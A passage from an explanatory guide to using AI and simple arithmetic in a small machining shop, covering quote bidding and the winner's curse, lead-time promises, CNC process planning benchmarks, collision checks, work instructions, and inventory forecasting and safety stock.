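The oil engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell described this winner's curse in 1971 for auctions of drilling rights, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the oil. *On Competitive Bidding* supports their hypothesis with a mathematical model and shows that it holds much more generally. Bazerman and Samuelson found in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* that greater uncertainty and more bidders both make the curse worse. In their experiment, described by Thaler (1988) in *The Winner's Curse*, business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The average estimate of the value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

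Thaler also reports on an experiment in which construction managers did no better than students, despite their experience of competing on low bids. The researchers thought the managers had relied on rules of thumb from their trade that did not carry over to the laboratory. *Bidding in Common Value Auctions* adds that the construction industry has mechanisms that let contractors escape the curse even after bidding too low. A machine shop may not have such mechanisms once it has signed a fixed price.

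To correct its bids, a shop can compare actual and estimated costs on the jobs it won. In the example with three shops, the winner's costs exceed its estimate by about 9%, so it should multiply future estimates by 1.09 before adding the margin. If only one shop does this, it wins about 14 quotes in 100 instead of 33 but earns about €94 on each job instead of €14, so its profit per 100 quotes rises from roughly €460 to €1,300. The jobs it still wins are the ones it underestimated even more, so it has to recalculate the factor as results come in. A shop with idle machines may reasonably correct less, because its rent is due whether or not it wins the work.

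The calculation assumes that the job costs every shop the same. A shop that wins because its machine is faster has no reason to worry. The winner's curse comes from uncertainty that all bidders share, such as the economist Somaini's example of possible difficulties in carrying out a project. When sellers share this uncertainty about costs, sensible ones bid more cautiously the more competitors they face.

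If all three shops halved their standard error to 5%, the expected margin would rise to €107. However, the car parts study's MAPE of 10% corresponds to a standard error of about 12.5% if the errors follow a bell curve. With a 10% markup and two equally accurate competitors, a shop using such a model would lose about €33 on each job it won.

### Pricing software that competitors share

A shop is free to train a model on its own quotes, but legal trouble can arise if competing shops subscribe to the same pricing service and the vendor uses one shop's confidential prices to advise another. Competition law in the European Union and the United States forbids competitors to coordinate their prices, including through software.

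In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a booking system shared by Lithuanian travel agencies had announced a cap on discounts in a message inside the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting publicly or reporting it. Since January 2026, a California law has expressly banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Before signing a contract for pricing software, a shop should ask the vendor in writing whose prices go into the recommendations, and it should stay free to ignore those recommendations.

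### How long an order takes

The brackets need 16 hours of machining and finishing, but the customer may wait weeks for them because other orders come first. Little's law gives the average wait:

average lead time = open jobs ÷ jobs finished per week

If a shop has 60 open jobs and finishes 12 a week, a job takes five weeks on average. This relationship, Little's law, holds whatever order the jobs are done in, as long as the number of open jobs stays roughly stable and includes those still waiting. If the shop accepts 15 jobs a week and finishes 12, it will have 90 open jobs after ten weeks, and a new job will take seven and a half weeks at the same pace.

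By the same formula, the shop has to keep its open jobs at 48 or fewer to get the average down to four weeks. Ata and Li (2026), in *Dynamic Control of a Make-to-Order Manufacturing System under Throughput Time Constraints*, likewise limited each product's open orders to its normal order rate multiplied by the longest permitted lead time. In two of their three simulated factories, they had to lower these limits by 7% to 9% to keep late orders to 1%.

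An average is a poor guide to a single order, so the shop should also check the free capacity of each machine group. Suppose the milling machines are full for three weeks, then have 6 free hours in week four and 40 in week five. The order's 9 hours of milling would then end in week five, followed by finishing. This check needs only current bookings and arithmetic, and the shop can leave the exact sequence of jobs to detailed planning.

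Manufacturers Alliance's *Operations Planning and Scheduling* quotes an executive at a component maker whose system compares each new order with the stock and what the factory can make in time. The company used to discover shortages only when loading the trucks. The executive says penalties for poor service have fallen by 75%, from $20–30 million a year to "the low single digits", although a 75% cut would leave $5–7.5 million. Much of the gain may come from checking earlier, which does not require AI.

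### Learning lead times

A model can learn lead times from finished orders much as it learns costs. Hake, Weigele and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Methods for Lead Time Prediction in Non-Cycled Areas*, did this at Porsche for the area where assembled cars go through individual tests and repairs. They again used boosted decision trees, with data on 80,495 cars, but predicted a time range instead of an exact time.

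The paper's headline accuracy of up to 90% relies on data recorded while the car was passing through the area, such as its parking locations and inspections, which is too late for promising a delivery date. With only the data known at entry, the model could predict whether a car would take more or less than 24 hours with an accuracy of up to 73%, compared with 55.7% for always answering "less". A shop quoting for brackets has even less information, because it has not yet made the part.

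The Porsche study also shows how such a model goes out of date. On 465 cars, the model beat the existing rule-based system by 32.8% for combustion cars but by only 11.5% for electric ones. Hake and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a process change on the electric line, after which the training data no longer matched the real work. Comparing predicted and actual times every week would reveal such a change early.

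### Which date to promise

Lead times are lopsided. A job can't finish much faster than usual, but a broken machine or missing material can delay it by weeks. Suppose the last 20 similar jobs took the following times:

| Weeks | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The jobs took five weeks on average, but a manufacturer that promised five weeks would have delivered late to five of the 20 customers. Promising eight weeks would have reduced that to two, because 90% of the jobs were finished within eight weeks (the 90th percentile).

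A model can predict such a percentile directly through quantile regression. For the 90th percentile, training penalises each day of underestimation nine times as heavily as a day of overestimation, which pushes the prediction up until about nine jobs in ten finish sooner than predicted. *A hybrid Graph-based Machine Learning Model for predicting Delivery Times* (2026) proposes quantile regression for transport times because the method can give uncertain routes a wider range than reliable ones. In a factory, it could likewise give a routine bracket a shorter promised delivery time than a part that needs an outside supplier.

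The right percentile depends on what a late delivery costs and how many customers a long wait drives away. If an order earns €200 and a late delivery costs €300, the five-week promise yields €125 on average and the eight-week promise €170. The longer promise is more profitable unless it loses more than about a quarter of the orders. The shop can later count how many deliveries were on time. If it aims for 90% and achieves 75%, the model or its data are wrong.

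### Which orders to accept when capacity is short

When the milling machines are the bottleneck, the shop should compare orders by what they earn per hour of milling. Rent and wages are due in any case, so the shop subtracts only the cost of material from the price. The brackets bring in €2,200 − €480 = €1,720 for 9 hours, or €191 an hour. Another order might bring in €2,400 after material for 16 hours, or €150 an hour. The brackets are the better choice if other work can fill the remaining 7 hours. If no other work arrives, the larger order earns more.

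The answer therefore depends on orders that have not come in yet, which is why researchers try reinforcement learning. *Decentralized Decision Making in Two Sided Manufacturing-as-a-Service Marketplaces* (2025) tests a learned policy against several simpler methods, one of which always takes the order with the highest revenue per hour until capacity runs out. A shop should ask for the same comparison before buying a learned system, because the simple rule costs almost nothing.

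The choice of reward matters at least as much as the algorithm. Jafari, Akhavan and Akbari (2025), in *Optimizing Dynamic Cellular Manufacturing System*, trained a policy on cases based on an Iranian factory that makes paper from stone powder. When profit was the only goal, the policy rejected about a quarter of the orders. When profit and avoiding rejections had equal weight, it rejected about 11%. Jafari and colleagues argue that accepting a less profitable order builds loyalty, but their simulation does not measure whether rejected customers come back. It also assumes that machines never break down. A manager has to set the weight, and should have a person review rejected orders from regular customers.

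A shop can also raise its prices as the backlog grows, so that fewer customers order, and outsource excess orders. Ata and Li used a neural network to work out when to do each. In simulation, their policy cost 8% to 10% less than the best of 12 simpler ones, with every policy tuned to keep late orders to about 1%. Policies that outsourced orders whenever a fixed limit was reached cost at least 16% more than their policy. But in the simulation, the manager knows exactly how demand responds to price. A catalogue manufacturer can estimate this from past sales, but a job shop that quotes for a different part each time has much less data to use. It could start with a fixed limit on open jobs and record the price and outcome of every quote, including the lost ones.

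## Planning how the part will be made

Once the customer accepts the quote, a planner turns the design file into a routing, an NC program and instructions for the machine operators. Suppose the bracket is an 80 × 60 × 10 mm aluminium plate with eight 6.5 mm through-holes and a pocket 5 mm deep. An experienced planner sees almost at once how to make it, but software has to work it out in steps, and an error in one step usually carries over into the next.

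### Recognising the features

The design file stores the bracket as surfaces and edges. It contains a cylinder 6.5 mm across, but often nothing that marks this cylinder as a hole to drill. Feature recognition groups the surfaces into holes, pockets, slots and other shapes that a shop can machine. Older programs use rules, such as treating a complete cylinder that faces inwards as a hole. Newer ones often use the same kind of neural network that predicted bending times from 3D models.

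The planning software in *MillBill* (2026) uses such a network to sort the surfaces into 24 kinds of feature. Ordinary geometry software then measures each feature on the exact model. The network can therefore misclassify a slot as a pocket, but it can't cause a 6.5 mm hole to be recorded as 8.5 mm. The network learned from synthetic parts, and the software fell back on rules for five of the 100 test designs.

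The software also matches notes from the drawing to the features and adds the operations the notes specify, such as cutting a thread. A misread note can therefore add a wrong operation to the routing.

### Choosing the sides and the clamping

A three-axis milling machine cuts from one direction at a time, so the planner has to decide which side of the part faces up and how often to turn it over. Each position is called a setup. A surface that is visible from above may still be out of reach, because the cutter sits in a wider holder. A 10 mm cutter that sticks out 30 mm from a 40 mm wide holder can't reach the floor of a narrow pocket 40 mm deep, because the holder would hit the top of the part first. MillBill checks what its milling cutters can reach from each of six directions, taking the holder into account. It starts with the direction that reaches the most material and adds others as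 needed.

After choosing a side, the planner must decide how to hold the part. A vice must grip the bracket firmly without bending it, and its jaws must stay out of the cutter's path. MillBill doesn't cover this problem. *OfficeTown* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that include designing two clamping fixtures. The task materials don't make clear whether the part's pin holes may be used to position it, so an agent that simply uses them is guessing. For the brackets, a machinist should choose the clamping and record the position of every clamp, because collision checks depend on those positions.

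### Tools, speeds and toolpaths

Standard practice is to machine the reference faces first, then rough out all the features, finish them, drill and thread the holes, and remove the burrs last. For each operation, the planner picks a cutter that fits the feature and suits the material. The spindle speed then follows from the cutting speed, which is how fast the cutting edge moves through the metal:

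spindle speed = 1,000 × cutting speed ÷ (π × cutter diameter)

The cutting speed is in metres per minute and the diameter in millimetres. Suppose the tool maker recommends 300 m/min for this aluminium and the cutter is 10 mm wide:

1,000 × 300 ÷ (3.14 × 10) ≈ 9,550 revolutions per minute

The feed is the speed at which the cutter advances. At 9,550 revolutions per minute, a cutter with three teeth that advances 0.05 mm per tooth moves at 9,550 × 3 × 0.05 ≈ 1,430 mm per minute.

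The arithmetic is easy, and the errors come from the numbers that people or software enter. If the material is really a stainless steel for which the tool maker allows only 100 m/min, the right speed is about 3,180 revolutions per minute, so the cutter would run three times too fast and soon wear out. If someone loads a 20 mm cutter where the program expects a 10 mm one, the cutting speed doubles.

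Language models can also introduce errors when they produce values from memory. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommended an 8 mm drill for a quarter-inch thread. The screw is only 6.35 mm thick, so it would fall through the hole. Giving a small model facts retrieved from machining documents raised its multiple-choice accuracy by 25 percentage points on 155 machining questions. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes than those in the study, but looking the value up takes little effort and gives the planner a source to check.

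The toolpath is the line along which the cutter moves. In G-code, the command G01 moves the cutter in a straight line at the set feed rate, usually while it is cutting, and G00 moves it through free air as fast as the machine can. A wrong number in a G01 command can spoil the part, and one in a G00 command can drive the tool into a clamp at full speed.

### Four ways to automate the planning

Rule-based planning software has existed for decades. It stores planners' knowledge as fixed rules, such as which operations produce a given kind of hole. According to Hoang and colleagues, it can make planning two to ten times faster, but it works poorly when a shape or material is new or a tool is missing. A related method finds a similar past part and reuses its routing. In one case they cite, this cut the time for routing a shaft from 50–80 minutes to about 15. These methods may be enough for a shop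 that makes mostly plain brackets.

A network can also learn to plan from examples. *CNCGEN* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generated about 50,000 synthetic machining plans, trained a network on 90% of them and tested it on another 5% and on 800 records from real machines. The network predicts operations, toolpaths and cutting values step by step and keeps track of the remaining material. On the synthetic test parts, it left 4.3% of the material it should have removed. On the real parts, it left 18.5% and cut away 1.3% of the metal that should have stayed. Experts had selected the 800 records from more than 2,000 and excluded unsuitable ones, so the network might do worse on a job shop's ordinary mix of orders.

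A correct list of operations is weak evidence of a correct part, which matters when judging other products. When Zhou and colleagues stopped the toolpaths from taking earlier cuts into account, the share of completely correct operation sequences barely fell, from 82.9% to 82.6%, but the score for removing the right material, where 1 is perfect, dropped from 0.90 to 0.31.

CNC-Net, an older network, left 66% of the surplus material on the real parts, even though it was given the correct regions to machine. Its results still scored 0.92 for overlap with the target shapes, almost the same as CNCGEN's 0.93. The blanks were already close to the finished shape, so even a barely machined one could score well.

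Zhou and colleagues measured the shapes on a grid of 4 mm cells. A 6.5 mm hole spans fewer than two cells, so the results can't show whether it is within 0.1 mm of the right size. The tests also didn't assess cutting forces, tool wear or whether the cutting values suited the material.

Language models can write the G-code themselves. In an early test that Hoang and colleagues describe, GPT-4 managed little beyond drilling. Current models do far better if they can first write and run their own geometry programs. The MillBill study tested three such models on 100 designs from a public library, in aluminium, steel, titanium and plastic. It simulated every G-code program and measured how much of the part's surface was within 0.1 mm of the design.

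MillBill itself gives the language model a smaller role. Geometry software prepares a standard plan, and the model may change the operations, their order, the tools and the cutting values. The model can use only tools from the library and does not write coordinates. The software then computes the toolpaths, simulates the cut, corrects the errors it can and returns the rest to the model, for at most three attempts.

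| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Cut too deep | Material left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B writing G-code (82 parts) | 7.9% | 39.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 writing G-code | 83.0% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra writing G-code (99 parts) | 94.3% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| MillBill without its language model | 97.0% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

When the small model Qwen3.8-27B wrote the programs alone, the parts scored lower than the 10.6% that uncut blanks would have scored. GPT-6 Astra did well on average but failed completely on some parts, including one where only 1.1% of the surface was right. Most mistakes by the models that wrote their own programs were in converting coordinates for sideways setups and allowing for tool size.

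The comparison somewhat favoured MillBill, which could revise its programs using the same simulator that produced the scores. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 got no feedback and had a budget of $2 per part. With only one attempt, MillBill scored 95.6%, reducing its lead over GPT-6 Astra from 3.1 points to 1.3. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead, with 90.2% against 89.3%. A better reason to prefer the divided approach is that a planner can review a list of operations and tools in minutes, but not thousands of coordinates.

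*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) divides the work similarly for a modular production system. A formal planner computes the sequence of steps, while language models interpret requests, explain failures and propose changes to the plant description. The system succeeded in 21 of 23 test cases. A user has to approve every change. This approval matters because the planner guarantees only that a plan fits the description. If the user approves a false statement about what a machine can do, the result is a formally correct plan that the machine can't carry out.

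### What the 97.0% measures

According to the MillBill paper, most of the gain comes from the software around the language model. When the standard plan was run on the same 100 parts without the language model, an average of 97.0% of a part's surface was within 0.1 mm of the design after a simulated cut. The software could still correct errors and rebuild the program in this test. It also still used a neural network to recognise features, so the 97.0% doesn't describe a system without AI.

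The software thus accounts for 2.7 points of the 3.1-point lead over GPT-6 Astra, and the language model for about 0.4. The model improved the result on 43 parts and worsened it on 23. The choice of setups mattered far more, as the score fell to 66.4% when the developers allowed cutting only from above.

The wall of one hole makes up about 1.5% of the bracket's surface, so a bracket missing that hole would still score about 98.5%, even though the customer would reject it. The 97.0% score therefore doesn't show how many parts were usable. To find that out, a buyer would need to ask how many parts had every feature within tolerance.

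Nobody cut metal in this test either. The simulation leaves out threads, tool wear, vibration and the bending of the cutter. The score depends only on where the cutter goes, so the bracket would score the same at 9,550 revolutions per minute as at 3,180. Cutting values therefore need a separate check.

### Checking for collisions

Simulation software moves a virtual tool through the program and reports any contact. It has to include the clamps and the tool holder, because a program that produces a perfect bracket in simulation can still drive the cutter into a clamp. MillBill's toolpath check doesn't include them.

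*Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs* (Lee, 2026) proposes a formal proof to complement simulation. The method divides the space inside the machine into small cells and labels each one as tool, fixture, stock or empty. For each move, a program lists every cell the tool could pass through, including a safety margin set by the user. For a rapid move, it lists all the cells in the box between the start and end points, because the machine may not travel in a straight line. The proof succeeds only if a rapid move passes through nothing but empty cells.

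Lee's example uses a single row of cells, with a clamp in cells 8 and 9. The tool is in cell 6, and a programming error sends it to cell 9. The move covers cells 6 to 9, including the two occupied by the clamp, so the proof fails before the machine starts.

*Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (Lee, 2026) adds a language model that writes the G-code. If the proof fails, the model receives the faulty line and the boundaries of the collision zone and tries again. The paper presents a design and leaves the experiments for later, so nobody knows yet how often the model would find a safe way around the clamp.

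A shop needs both the proof and MillBill's simulation, because each checks something the other does not. The simulation compares the result with the design but ignores the clamps. Lee's rule for cutting moves lets the tool pass through any stock, including the stock that should become the finished bracket, so a program that milled the bracket in half could pass the proof.

Neither the proof nor a simulation can detect a clamp mounted in the wrong place. The proof takes the clamp positions from the setup data, as does any simulation that includes clamps. If the plan puts a clamp to the left of the pocket and the machinist mounts it on the right, the proof is still valid for the planned setup, but that is not the setup on the machine. The same applies to a wrong tool, a wrong tool length or a workpiece that slips. Lee acknowledges that changing the fixture can cause a collision on a previously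 sound toolpath.

### Planned times that are too short

The software can calculate a milling time from the toolpath. At 1,430 mm per minute, a 2.6-metre path takes 1.8 minutes, or 6 hours for 200 brackets. But the machine also slows down at corners and changes tools, and someone has to swap the brackets. If that adds 54 seconds per bracket, each one takes 2.7 minutes and the job takes 9 hours, so the routing and any schedule based on it would be 3 hours short.

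The time needed for manual work such as finishing is harder to calculate. Industrial engineers often add up standard times for small movements such as reaching and grasping. Von Arx, Schlafly and Fuge (2026) note in *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* that these standard times deviate from measured times, depending on the distance of the movement and the precision required. Their software shortened the estimated assembly time of 136 products by 35% compared with a simpler method. However, the estimate was based on a robot arm's movements, so it doesn't show how much time a person would save.

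The solution is to time the first ten brackets, including loading and tool changes, and correct the routing the same day. If measured times are regularly 50% above the calculated ones, the planner can add 50% to the calculated times for new parts.

### Work instructions

People who clamp, deburr and assemble parts need written instructions, and language models write them fluently. In *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models*, D'Souza, Khan and colleagues (2026) use the model only for wording. Their software stores the parts, quantities, materials and tightening torques, and computes the assembly order from stored rules about what must come first. The model then writes one sentence for each step, using only the facts for that step. Automatic checks add warnings, and the software blocks the export until a person has resolved every required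 flag.

D'Souza and colleagues report a single run on a small built-in assembly. The manual took about half a minute to produce, followed the stored order, and gave the right torque and number of bolts. But it put an electrical warning on the motor's bracket, because a rule adds this warning to any part with "motor" in its name. A second check by a language model did not flag this. Such a rule would also miss a real motor if the designer had named it "drive unit".

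Software by von Arx and colleagues needs only the shapes of the parts and works out the assembly order by taking the product apart in a simulator. It chose the right tool for 140 of 158 parts (88.6%). An AI model evaluated the assembly manuals, so the study doesn't show whether a person could build the products from them.

An instruction that reads well can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. "Brush the chips out of the pocket, then turn the bracket over" doesn't mention that the spindle must have stopped. According to *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025), the only way to find omissions so far is to compare the text with its source by hand. The reviewer should therefore go through the routing and the shop's safety rules and check that each item appears in the instructions.

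*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice of industrial language models, separates the diagnosis of a fault from the action that follows, since a correct diagnosis can lead to an unsafe action. Under its scoring rules, strengths elsewhere can't compensate for such an action. The same rule should apply to work instructions, so that one unsafe step is enough to reject the whole sheet, however good the rest is.

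### Keeping planners able to plan

All these reviews need someone who can tell a good plan from a bad one. *Transforming Remanufacturing Automation with Large Language Models* (2026) states that planning the restoration of used products depends on experience from many past cases, which is hard to formalise. The same is probably true of planning in a job shop. A trainee who only approves finished plans gets little practice in making them. The shop may not notice the missing skill until the software fails on an unusual part and nobody can plan it by hand.

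One precaution is to have each planner plan one part a month without the software and compare the result with the software's plan for setups, tools and measured time. Another is to record why a planner changed a plan. The software of D'Souza and colleagues applies a reviewer's corrections to the current manual but doesn't learn from them, so the next manual can repeat the mistake. They also warn that learning from corrections could reinforce a reviewer's errors, so a second planner should confirm a correction before it becomes a rule.

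### Checks before the first cut

Different checks catch different errors:

| Error | Simulation against the design | Collision proof | Check in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program cuts into the bracket | Finds it | Misses it | Measure the first bracket |
| Rapid move hits a correctly mounted clamp | Finds it only if the model includes clamps | Finds it | Dry run |
| Clamp in the wrong place | Misses it | Misses it | Compare with the setup sheet, then dry run |
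| Wrong tool or tool length | Misses it | Misses it | Measure the tool in the machine |
| Wrong cutting speed | Misses it | Misses it | Compare with the tool maker's table |
| Wrong thread | Misses it in MillBill | Misses it | Thread gauge |

The first checks happen at the desk, where someone confirms the drawing version and checks the readings that the estimator left for later. The planner then compares the material and cutting values with the tool maker's table and runs the simulation and a collision check on the final program. Any later change to the program, even to a single line, means running both again.

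At the machine, the machinist compares the clamps with the setup sheet, measures the tools and checks the zero point, the position from which the program measures all distances. The program text alone doesn't show the state of the machine, so *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) proposes that an AI model check the program together with the machine's operator screen, which a machinist can also do by eye.

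For the dry run, the machinist raises the zero point by perhaps 50 mm, so that the cutter moves through the air above the bracket, and runs the program slowly with a hand near the stop button. A tool heading for a clamp is then easy to see. The shop then cuts one bracket at reduced feed and measures every dimension before making the other 199. A spoiled bracket costs about €10, while a collision can damage the spindle and cost thousands. But reducing the feed doesn't correct a wrong spindle speed, so the machinist should also look at the cutting edge after the first part. If someone moves a clamp or replaces a tool later in the batch, the machinist repeats the checks for that clamp or tool.

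## Securing materials and suppliers

The brackets start as aluminium blanks, pieces of plate that a supplier has already sawn to size, and the shop can't mill anything until they arrive. The shop has to work out how many to buy, when to order them and from whom. Much of this is arithmetic that needs no AI. The hard parts are predicting what customers will order next and how punctual the supplier will be.

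### Calculating what to buy

Material requirements planning starts with the customers' orders and the bill of materials, a list of everything that goes into one unit of a product. The program multiplies the two, subtracts what the shop already has or has ordered, and counts back from the date when the material is needed. For the brackets, the result might look like this:

| Step | Blanks |
|---|---|
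| 200 brackets with one blank each | 200 |
| Spares for scrap | +10 |
| In stock | −80 |
| Part of that stock reserved for another job | +30 |
| Already ordered and arriving in time | −50 |
| To buy | 110 |

If milling starts in week 10 and the supplier needs 4 weeks, the purchase order has to go out in week 6. For a frame that contains two brackets and eight screws, the program repeats this calculation at each level, from frames to brackets to blanks.

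Any error in the records carries through to the result. If someone took 30 blanks from the shelf without recording it, the shop still buys 110, and the milling machine runs out after 180. Counting a few items on the shelf every week can prevent this, which no forecasting software can do. A model trained on past jobs can predict two of the inputs, scrap and delivery times.

The calculation is enough if customers will wait for the material. If they want brackets in three weeks and aluminium takes four, the shop has to buy before the orders arrive, so it needs a forecast. Suppose several regular customers order parts made from the same blank, and the shop uses an average of 200 blanks a week.

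### Forecasting demand

One of the oldest methods, exponential smoothing, corrects each forecast by a fraction of the last error. If the forecast was 200, the shop used 240 and the fraction is 0.2, the next forecast is 208. ARIMA, another classical family of formulas, predicts the next value from recent values and recent errors. Foundation models, which are newer, are large neural networks trained on many data series. A company can apply them to its own numbers without further training.

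*Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared Google's foundation model TimesFM-3 with classical forecasting methods on 7,200 artificial time series, which the model could not have seen in training. Neither approach was best in every case. TimesFM-3 was the safer choice, because its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times that of the best in some cases. The classical methods did worst on seasonal series with only two years of monthly data. With four or more years, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on one type of seasonal data. A shop can't simply install TimesFM-3, however, because its licence excludes commercial use, and the four other foundation models in the study were less robust.

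TimesFM-3 also had no advantage over simple benchmarks on intermittent demand, where most periods have no orders. This pattern is typical of spare parts, and it makes the usual measures of accuracy misleading. Suppose customers buy 10 units of a part in one month out of five and none in the other four. A forecast of zero every month is wrong by 10 units in total. A forecast of 2, the true average, is wrong by 2 units in each of four months and by 8 in the fifth, for a total of 16. The zero forecast looks more accurate, but a shop that relies on it will never have the part in stock.

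*Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) tested 38 forecasting methods on a spare-parts contract in which 70% of the monthly demand figures were zero. It then replayed 20,330 actual orders to see how many each method's stock levels could have filled completely. The more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders, with a correlation of −0.555 between the rankings for accuracy and for complete orders. Correcting a bias in how the foundation model Chronos-2 rescales its data raised its share of complete orders from 54% to 63% without retraining.

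*Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting* (2025), which covers materials planning at a large manufacturer, calls statistical methods designed for intermittent demand indispensable for spare parts. In the tests by Chin and colleagues, however, several of these methods were among the least accurate because they predicted demand in months that had none. Such forecasts lead to more stock, which can improve service but costs money, so a company should compare forecasting methods by how many orders each one lets it fill for the same spending on stock.

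In a factory, one missing part can hold up a whole job. If a product needs five purchased parts and each is available 95% of the time, all five are available only 77% of the time, assuming the shortages are independent.

### Setting the safety stock

Even a good forecast is sometimes too low, so the shop keeps safety stock, extra blanks for uncertain demand and late deliveries. Suppose weekly demand averages 200 blanks with a standard deviation of 40, and delivery always takes exactly 4 weeks. To have a 95% chance of not running out before a delivery arrives, the shop needs:

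safety stock = 1.645 × weekly deviation × √(lead time in weeks)

1.645 × 40 × √4 ≈ 132

The factor is 1.645 because a value that follows the bell curve falls below its average plus 1.645 standard deviations 95% of the time. The square root appears because high and low weeks partly cancel out. If a better forecast reduces the standard deviation of the error to 30, the safety stock falls by a quarter to 99, which looks like a good argument for forecasting software.

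Real suppliers are less punctual. If the lead time itself varies with a standard deviation of one week, a typical delay costs the shop another 200 blanks, and the formula needs a second term:

safety stock = 1.645 × √(lead time × weekly deviation² + weekly demand² × lead-time deviation²)

1.645 × √(4 × 40² + 200² × 1²) ≈ 354

The same improvement in the forecast now lowers the safety stock only from 354 to 343:

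| Deviation of the lead time | Safety stock, demand deviation 40 | Safety stock, demand deviation 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 132 | 99 |
| Half a week | 211 | 192 |
| One week | 354 | 343 |

Under the square root, demand contributes 6,400 and the lead time 40,000, so most of the stock covers variation in the supplier's lead time. Halving that variation saves 143 blanks, while the better forecast saves 11. Abdelaal quotes McKinsey's prediction that AI will reduce forecasting errors in supply chains by 20% to 50%. Even a 50% reduction would leave this shop with 336 blanks. Before buying forecasting software, a company should therefore calculate both terms from its own purchase records and work on the larger one.

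A company can reduce variation in lead times by agreeing on fixed delivery days or by having the supplier hold finished blanks. Predicting lead times can also help. *Process-Aware Procurement Lead Time Prediction for Shipyard Delay Mitigation* (2026) used a log of every purchasing step to predict when pipe parts for ships would arrive, and its method was more accurate than the others it tested. Such a prediction lowers the safety stock only if it is available when the shop places the order. The planner can still use a later prediction to reschedule the work.

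The formula assumes a bell curve, but late deliveries are often much later than the curve predicts, so it is safer to check the result against the worst delays of the past two years. The formula also assumes that someone checks the stock constantly. For less frequent checks, Chin and colleagues add the time between checks to the lead time. With a weekly check, the shop has to cover five weeks, and the first result rises from 132 to 147.

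### Learned ordering at large retailers

A company can train a program to choose order quantities directly, instead of forecasting demand and then applying a formula. Reinforcement learning suits this task because the program can test different orders against years of past demand. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), early attempts could match good conventional rules on some standard problems, but only after extensive tuning, and specialised rules often performed better.

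*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes the first large field trial, in which Amazon randomly assigned 10,000 products to either a learned policy or its existing system for 26 weeks. Stock was about 12% lower under the learned policy (±6 percentage points), with no detectable change in revenue.

The training simulator assumed that suppliers always deliver the full quantity. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) added partial and staggered deliveries, and the resulting policy behaved quite differently. In two further randomised trials, it raised sales by 3.4% and 1.8% but increased stock by 11.1% and 3.3%. Its financial score, revenue minus purchasing costs, improved by 3.5% and 2.7%.

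The Chinese company Alibaba has gone furthest in using AI for restocking. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has managed restocking since October 2025 for all products that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall platform, covering over a million combinations of product and warehouse. A neural network sets a target stock level, and the program subtracts the stock on hand and on order to get the order quantity. This makes obvious mistakes less likely, such as a large order for a product that already fills the warehouse.

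In a pilot on products that Alibaba chose for their badly managed stock, the system reduced time in stock by 9.5 days. After the main rollout, the reduction was one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in how often products ran out. The difference shows how much a pilot can overstate a system's benefit when a company starts with its worst cases. The later figures also depend on a simulation of what the old system would have done. Alibaba estimates that the reduction saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs, on stock worth about 5 billion yuan.

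The retailer JD.com ran a 30-day field experiment in September 2025, and its model was managing 331 products by October. *ORPR* (2025) reports cost savings and faster turnover but omits the stockout rate and the resulting losses, because nobody could observe the missed sales. When missed sales aren't counted, a model can reduce stock costs simply by holding too little stock.

None of these companies is a manufacturer. A retailer that runs out of a product loses some sales, while a factory that runs out of one part may have to stop an assembly line. Xie and colleagues trained their system with fixed lead times, typically of 5 or 7 days, and warn that a policy trained this way may hold too little stock if lead times are highly random. This is the problem in the bracket example. A small shop doesn't have the data to train such a system, but it can use the same structure by setting a target with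 the safety stock formula and ordering whatever is missing.

### Choosing a supplier

Software can use purchase records to rate suppliers by price, punctuality and the share of defective deliveries, but its ratings depend on which records it gets. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company whose products stay in use for 20 to 25 years but which introduced its ERP system only five years ago. Information about suppliers of earlier product versions is scattered across spreadsheets, and some is inaccessible because the purchasing staff who devised the filing system have retired. A rating system trained on the ERP data therefore favours newer suppliers, although the older ones may have made good deliveries for decades.

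The company can find the problem by printing the number of deliveries and the period covered next to each score. Without these figures, a score calculated from five years of data looks just like one calculated from twenty-five. Suppose a new supplier has made 3 deliveries, all on time, and an old one has made 200, of which 190 were on time. The software ranks the new supplier first, with 100% against 95%. But even a supplier that delivers on time only 37% of the time would manage three punctual deliveries in a row about once in twenty tries. Below perhaps 20 deliveries, the software should show "not enough data" and leave the judgement to the buyer.

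Some of the data come from suppliers, and often nobody has checked them. Brintrup and colleagues describe a food manufacturer that builds an allergen database from information other companies provide. One unreported allergen could lead to a wrong label. In another case, a consultancy estimates companies' carbon emissions from the reports of similar companies, which are already wrong.

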